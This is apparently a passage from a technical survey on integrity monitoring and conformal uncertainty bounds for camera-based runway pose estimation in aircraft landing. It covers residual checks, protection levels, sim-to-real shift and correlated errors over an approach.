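When only one corner moves, the points no longer fit any pose and the residual grows at a rate that depends on the corner. Moving a near corner sideways mostly changes the width of the near end, which PnP fits by adjusting the estimated distance. The corner therefore has to move about 20 pixels before the residual triggers the alarm.

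When all four corners shift together, they fit a wrong heading with zero residual. For a 3-pixel shift, that heading would differ from an accurate inertial sensor's by only 0.09 degrees. Ordinary corner noise gives the heading a standard deviation of 0.04 degrees, so a difference of this size is weak evidence of a fault. The error in the last row changes the heading by 0.22 degrees, which is easier to notice and much more important to catch.

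The 184-metre fault is nearly invisible in this example. At 2,000 metres from the threshold, it widens the far end by less than a pixel and gives a residual of 0.6, but the height estimate is wrong by almost 5 metres. So the clear separation that Valentin and colleagues found may not extend to long runways seen from far away.

Discarding uncertain keypoints can disable the residual check. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* recommends removing keypoints with a large reported uncertainty before PnP. This improved calibration on runway images, but if only three of the four corners remain, PnP has six image coordinates to fit six pose unknowns, and the residual is always zero. A system that removes keypoints therefore needs extra keypoints or an orientation from another source.

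### From an alarm to a protection level

A passed check doesn't limit the pose error by itself. Bruvik and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Valentin's, derive the missing bound for each axis of the pose:

protection level = g·λ + k·σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the pose estimate on that axis, and k is the number of standard deviations needed to cover ordinary noise. The other term accounts for a fault that the check missed. The slope g is the largest pose error per unit of residual that any fault can produce. The factor λ is the size, in units of residual, of the largest fault that the check could miss with the permitted probability.

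Some combinations of corner errors leave no residual, so the protection level would be infinite if all faults were allowed. Bruvik and colleagues therefore restrict the faults they consider. With four corners and an unknown orientation, they can cover a fault in one corner but not faults in two.

The calculation allows an integrity risk and a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 each, and assumes that each corner has a one in 10,000 chance of a fault. With spreads of 1 pixel, the sideways protection level in the running example is about 90 metres, of which about 70 come from a possible fault in a near corner, so guidance with a 9-metre alert limit would never be available. If the orientation is supplied, the protection level falls to about 8 metres, just within the limit.

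The assumed fault rate is a placeholder, since runway networks have no fault record comparable to that for satellites. The assumption that corners fail independently is more worrying. The chance that at least one of four corners is faulty is about 4 in 10,000. If only one in forty of these events had a cause that affects several corners, such as glare or a parallel taxiway, the unmonitored events alone would account for the entire permitted risk.

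The bell curve also has to hold for errors too rare to check with the available data. Here k is about 4.6, which corresponds to errors that occur a few times in a million, but the 1,261 validation images contain only about 10,000 corner coordinates. For pictures of people, *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* found that large errors were more common than a bell curve predicts, though the fit was much better for runways.

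### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction avoids the bell curve by ranking errors that have already occurred. Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, applied it to keypoints read from heatmaps. For each of n labelled calibration images, they compute one score:

s = maxₖ pₖ · ‖yₖ − qₖ‖

For keypoint k, qₖ is the heatmap cell with the highest probability, pₖ is that probability, and yₖ is the true position. The score is large when the network is confident and wrong. With 200 calibration images and a 90% target, the threshold τ is the 181st smallest score, because 90% of 201 is 180.9, which rounds up to 181. On a new image, the bound for each keypoint is a disk around qₖ with radius τ/pₖ. If τ is 2 pixels, the radius is 4 pixels when pₖ is 0.5 and 20 pixels when pₖ is 0.1.

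If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking. The score is therefore among the lowest 181 with a probability of just over 90%. When it is, every true keypoint lies in its disk, so the true pose is among the poses that project all keypoints into their disks.

Each image gets a single score for its worst keypoint, so the 90% applies to all keypoints at once. This is not true of separately calibrated bounds, like those of Shaikewitz and colleagues. If the errors were independent, ten bounds at 90% each would all hold only 35% of the time. However, with a single score, one keypoint that is often wrong enlarges the disks of all the others.

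Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value lies inside the bound. The 90% coverage is an average over all images and all possible calibration sets. Coverage could be 99% in clear weather and 50% in glare. It also varies with the calibration set, and is usually between about 86% and 95% when the set has 200 images.

Yang and Pavone tested the method on 1,214 images of eight household objects, including the 200 they had used for calibration. Coverage was mostly within 5 percentage points of the target, but some bounds were useless because they allowed a rotation error of 180 degrees. Computing the worst pose error took about 8 seconds per image, far too slow for a camera that takes six images a second.

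### New conditions and attackers

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, which means shuffling the calibration images and the new image together would not change their joint distribution. New weather or a change from simulated to real images breaks this condition.

*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* measured the effect with the same method. It calibrated on rendered pictures of a satellite and tested on photographs of a mock-up under soft light and under a harsh lamp. A failure counts as flagged if no pose fits all the disks, and as silent if some poses fit but the true one is not among them:

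| Calibration images (target 90%) | Test light | Covered | Flagged | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered | Soft | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| Rendered | Harsh | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| Rendered, restyled to look real | Soft | 93.6% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Rendered, restyled to look real | Harsh | 92.9% | 4.2% | 2.9% |

Plain rendered images gave 31.2% coverage in soft light and 10.6% in harsh light, against a target of 80%. Over 40% of all images were silent failures.

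An image-translation network produced the restyled versions by changing the appearance of the rendered pictures but keeping their geometry, so the original labels still applied. In the examples shown, restyling increased the median disk radius from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. For comparison, the whole near end of the runway in the running example is only 45 pixels wide at 2,000 metres. The translation network also needs unlabelled photographs of the new conditions, so this method doesn't help with weather that nobody has photographed.

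The loss of coverage can't exceed the total variation distance between the distributions of the old and new scores, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If that distance is 0.2, a 90% bound still covers at least 70%. But measuring the distance requires labelled images from the new conditions, and the designer could use those images to recalibrate instead.

Runway networks have the same problem. The first LARD dataset includes some footage of real landings, but according to Bougacha and colleagues, its synthetic images all come from Google Earth Studio. Virtual globes like this can't simulate clouds or changing weather and offer little support for night scenes, so the calibration that Valentin and colleagues measured is probably weak evidence of calibration in fog or darkness. In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Airbus researchers describe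 a foggy approach to Charlotte where the network failed in several frames and the reported uncertainties did not consistently show it.

An attacker breaks exchangeability deliberately. Even if a bound covers 99.9% of ordinary images, the attacker can search for one it doesn't cover and show it to the camera. That image's place in the ranking is no longer random, so the 99.9% figure does not apply to it.

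### Choosing between worst-case and probabilistic tolerances

A worst-case tolerance requires an input set with an exact boundary, but not information about how likely each image is. This suits an attack, provided the designer can specify what the attacker can change. If the set allows pixel changes up to ε, a proof covers every such change, but it does not cover a painted marking beside the runway.

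A probabilistic tolerance needs sample images that represent the conditions in service, but no such boundary. This suits weather, because nobody can define the set of all foggy images, but an airline can collect thousands of them. It also lets a designer accept a rare failure in weather too bad for a worst-case proof. The result is less reliable the more the weather on the day differs from the samples.

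The two can be combined. For each calibration image, a verification tool computes an upper limit on the score over all small pixel changes, and the designer ranks these limits instead of the ordinary scores. With a 90% target, at least 90% of new images from the same conditions are then covered, whatever small change an attacker makes to them. This method treats the weather statistically and the attack as a worst case. Loose verification bounds would enlarge the disks. The tool would also have to bound the peak probability as well as the position.

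### From one image to a whole landing

At the same failure rate per image, errors in the reported bound are far more dangerous if they persist for a whole approach than if they are independent from image to image. An airliner covers the last 2,300 metres in about 33 seconds, during which a camera like Daedalean's takes about 200 images. If the true position lies outside the bound on 1% of images and these failures are independent, 87% of landings contain at least one, but each lasts a fraction of a second and hardly moves the aircraft. If failures instead persist for a whole approach, 99% of landings have none, and in the remaining 1% the bound is wrong throughout.

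Yang and Pavone warn that exchangeability typically fails when the calibration images come from a single video, because neighbouring frames resemble each other. A thousand frames from one landing approach contain much less information than a thousand from different approaches.

Correlated errors also make a Kalman filter understate its uncertainty. In Daedalean's flights, errors stayed correlated for about 18 frames. Over 18 equally accurate frames, a filter that assumes independent errors reduces its reported spread by a factor of about 4, even if the actual error hasn't shrunk. The protection level computed from that spread would be too small by up to the same factor.

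Repeated checks also help less when their errors are correlated. Suppose a fault has an even chance of triggering the alarm on each image, and the system can check twelve images in the 2 seconds it has to raise an alert. Twelve independent checks would all miss the fault about once in 4,000 times, but if the noise is the same on every image, they would miss it half the time. At a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 images, independent false alarms would interrupt 18% of landings. Requiring three alarms in a row would nearly eliminate these interruptions if the false alarms are independent, but would help little if one cause produces all three.

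A designer can avoid assumptions about how images within an approach are correlated by ranking complete approaches instead of images, much as Geng and colleagues did with complete runs. Each approach's score is the worst score among its images. In the example, 200 recorded approaches would replace the 200 calibration images and support a bound that holds throughout 90% of landings.
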